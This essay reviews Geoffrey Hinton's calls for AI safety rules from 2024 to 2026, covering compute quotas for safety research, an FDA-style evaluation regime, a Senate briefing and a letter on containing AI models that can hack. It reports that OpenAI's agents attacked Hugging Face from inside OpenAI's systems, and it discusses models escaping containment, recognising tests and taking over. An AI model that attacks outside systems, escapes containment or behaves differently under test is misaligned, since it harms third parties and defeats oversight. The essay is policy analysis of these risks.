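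Hinton later backed a legal challenge to OpenAI's plan to end its original non-profit's full control of the business. In a statement quoted by The Logic, he said that letting the company drop its commitments when they became inconvenient would send "a very bad message" to other developers. OpenAI argued that it needed the new structure to raise enough money to keep advancing AI.

He repeated the point about profit, without naming a company, at the Nobel banquet on 10 December 2024. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* reprints the speech, in which he said there was now evidence that if companies seeking short-term profits created superintelligent beings, "our safety will not be the top priority". He asked governments and international organisations to deal with misuse, and called for urgent research on how to stop such beings from wanting control.

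His own account of Google suggests that competition matters at least as much as profit. He told BNN Bloomberg that Google had kept its early chatbots private because it worried that prejudiced remarks from them would damage its reputation. Google was already profitable then, but it stopped holding its chatbots back after OpenAI and Microsoft released theirs. Hinton thought that if any one company now stopped competing, the others would continue.

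### A third of the computing power

Hinton therefore wanted governments to make every large company spend more on safety. In his call with Nobel Prize Outreach on 8 October, he said this would prevent companies like OpenAI from putting safety research "on the back burner". He gave no figure then, but he had told BNN Bloomberg in June that safety should get 20% to 30% of computing power, and in 2025 he told CBS News it should be "like a third". According to The Logic, he had also signed an earlier letter calling for at least a third of budgets, which is a different measure because budgets also cover staff.

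He told Onmanorama that the companies should use these resources to study, while AI agents are still slightly less intelligent than people, how the agents might try to take over. He also said developers should train models on carefully chosen examples of ethical behaviour before showing them any unethical behaviour.

A third is a lot to ask, but an invented example suggests that the delay might be bearable. Suppose a company gives 2% of its computing power to safety, and its total computing power doubles every year. Raising the share to a third would reduce what is left for everything else from 98% to 67%. Growth would make up the difference in just under seven months, and the company would then stay about seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. A company that did this alone might lose customers to a rival, but if every company did it, they would all keep their relative positions.

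Hinton made this argument to BNN Bloomberg, saying he was "not sure they would object if all of them had to do it". But CBS News found that the leading AI companies supported regulation in general while mostly opposing the specific rules lawmakers had proposed. Hetzner reports that California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 after prominent investors lobbied against it.

Enforcing the quota would be harder than setting it. CBS News asked the companies how much of their computing power went to safety research, and none gave a figure. Even an honest company would struggle to decide what counts as safety research. Training a chatbot to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could meet much of its quota by relabelling work it already planned to do.

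Hinton made another version of this demand at the press conference on 8 October. According to the University of Toronto, he said that many of the best young researchers should work on safety and that governments should force large companies to provide the computing facilities those researchers need. It is much easier for an inspector to check how many hours of computing a company gave to outside researchers than whether an internal project was really about safety.

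### The Senate briefing and the containment letter

By September 2026 Hinton was asking for more than research. Senator Bernie Sanders invited him to speak at a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other speakers as the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures, according to Ma.

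He wanted the government to have independent evaluators test AI models. Several leading companies had backed calls to slow down, which he considered better than nothing but not enough. He told *The Atlantic* that the senators had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that requires drug companies to show a medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

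The comparison is useful because it places the burden of proof on the company, but approval before sale would come too late for some of the dangers Hinton describes. A new drug does little harm in a laboratory, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own systems, so the harm did not depend on a sale. Evaluators would therefore need access to models during training, as well as tests that the models could not recognise as tests.

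Hinton also said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. That comparison is attractive to senators who worry about losing a valuable industry. But regulation also needs a brake, even if the government rarely uses it, because someone must have the power to stop a company that wants to go ahead with a model an evaluator has found dangerous.

Congress did not move quickly. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that they had no consensus and that President Trump remained opposed. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled less than two weeks after the briefing.

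On 13 October Hinton joined Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists in an open letter calling for an international body to oversee AI models that can hack. Constantin reported that the body would set standards for keeping these models inside the systems where their developers put them, and would record each containment failure. The proposal addresses both of Hinton's warnings, because a model that can break into other computers would be useful to criminals and dangerous if it acted on its own. A shared record would also let companies learn from each other's mistakes. But they would have to report failures that embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits, so governments would probably need to make reporting compulsory.

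International competition is the most serious obstacle to all this. In his October 2024 call with Nobel Prize Outreach, Hinton praised the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed to limit risky genetic research. He expected AI to be much harder to restrain because it has many more practical uses. But he had told BNN Bloomberg that no country wants a superintelligence to take over, "and that will force them to coordinate".

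"Force" is too strong, because two governments can both fear a takeover and still race if each trusts its own engineers more than the other's or suspects the other of cheating. They do share an interest in preventing a takeover, and it is stronger than their shared interest in preventing much of the misuse Hinton fears, because governments themselves carry out cyberattacks and buy weapons. This complicates the scientists' proposal. Many states want their own models to be able to hack, so a government might agree that such models must never escape and still refuse to let foreign inspectors examine them.
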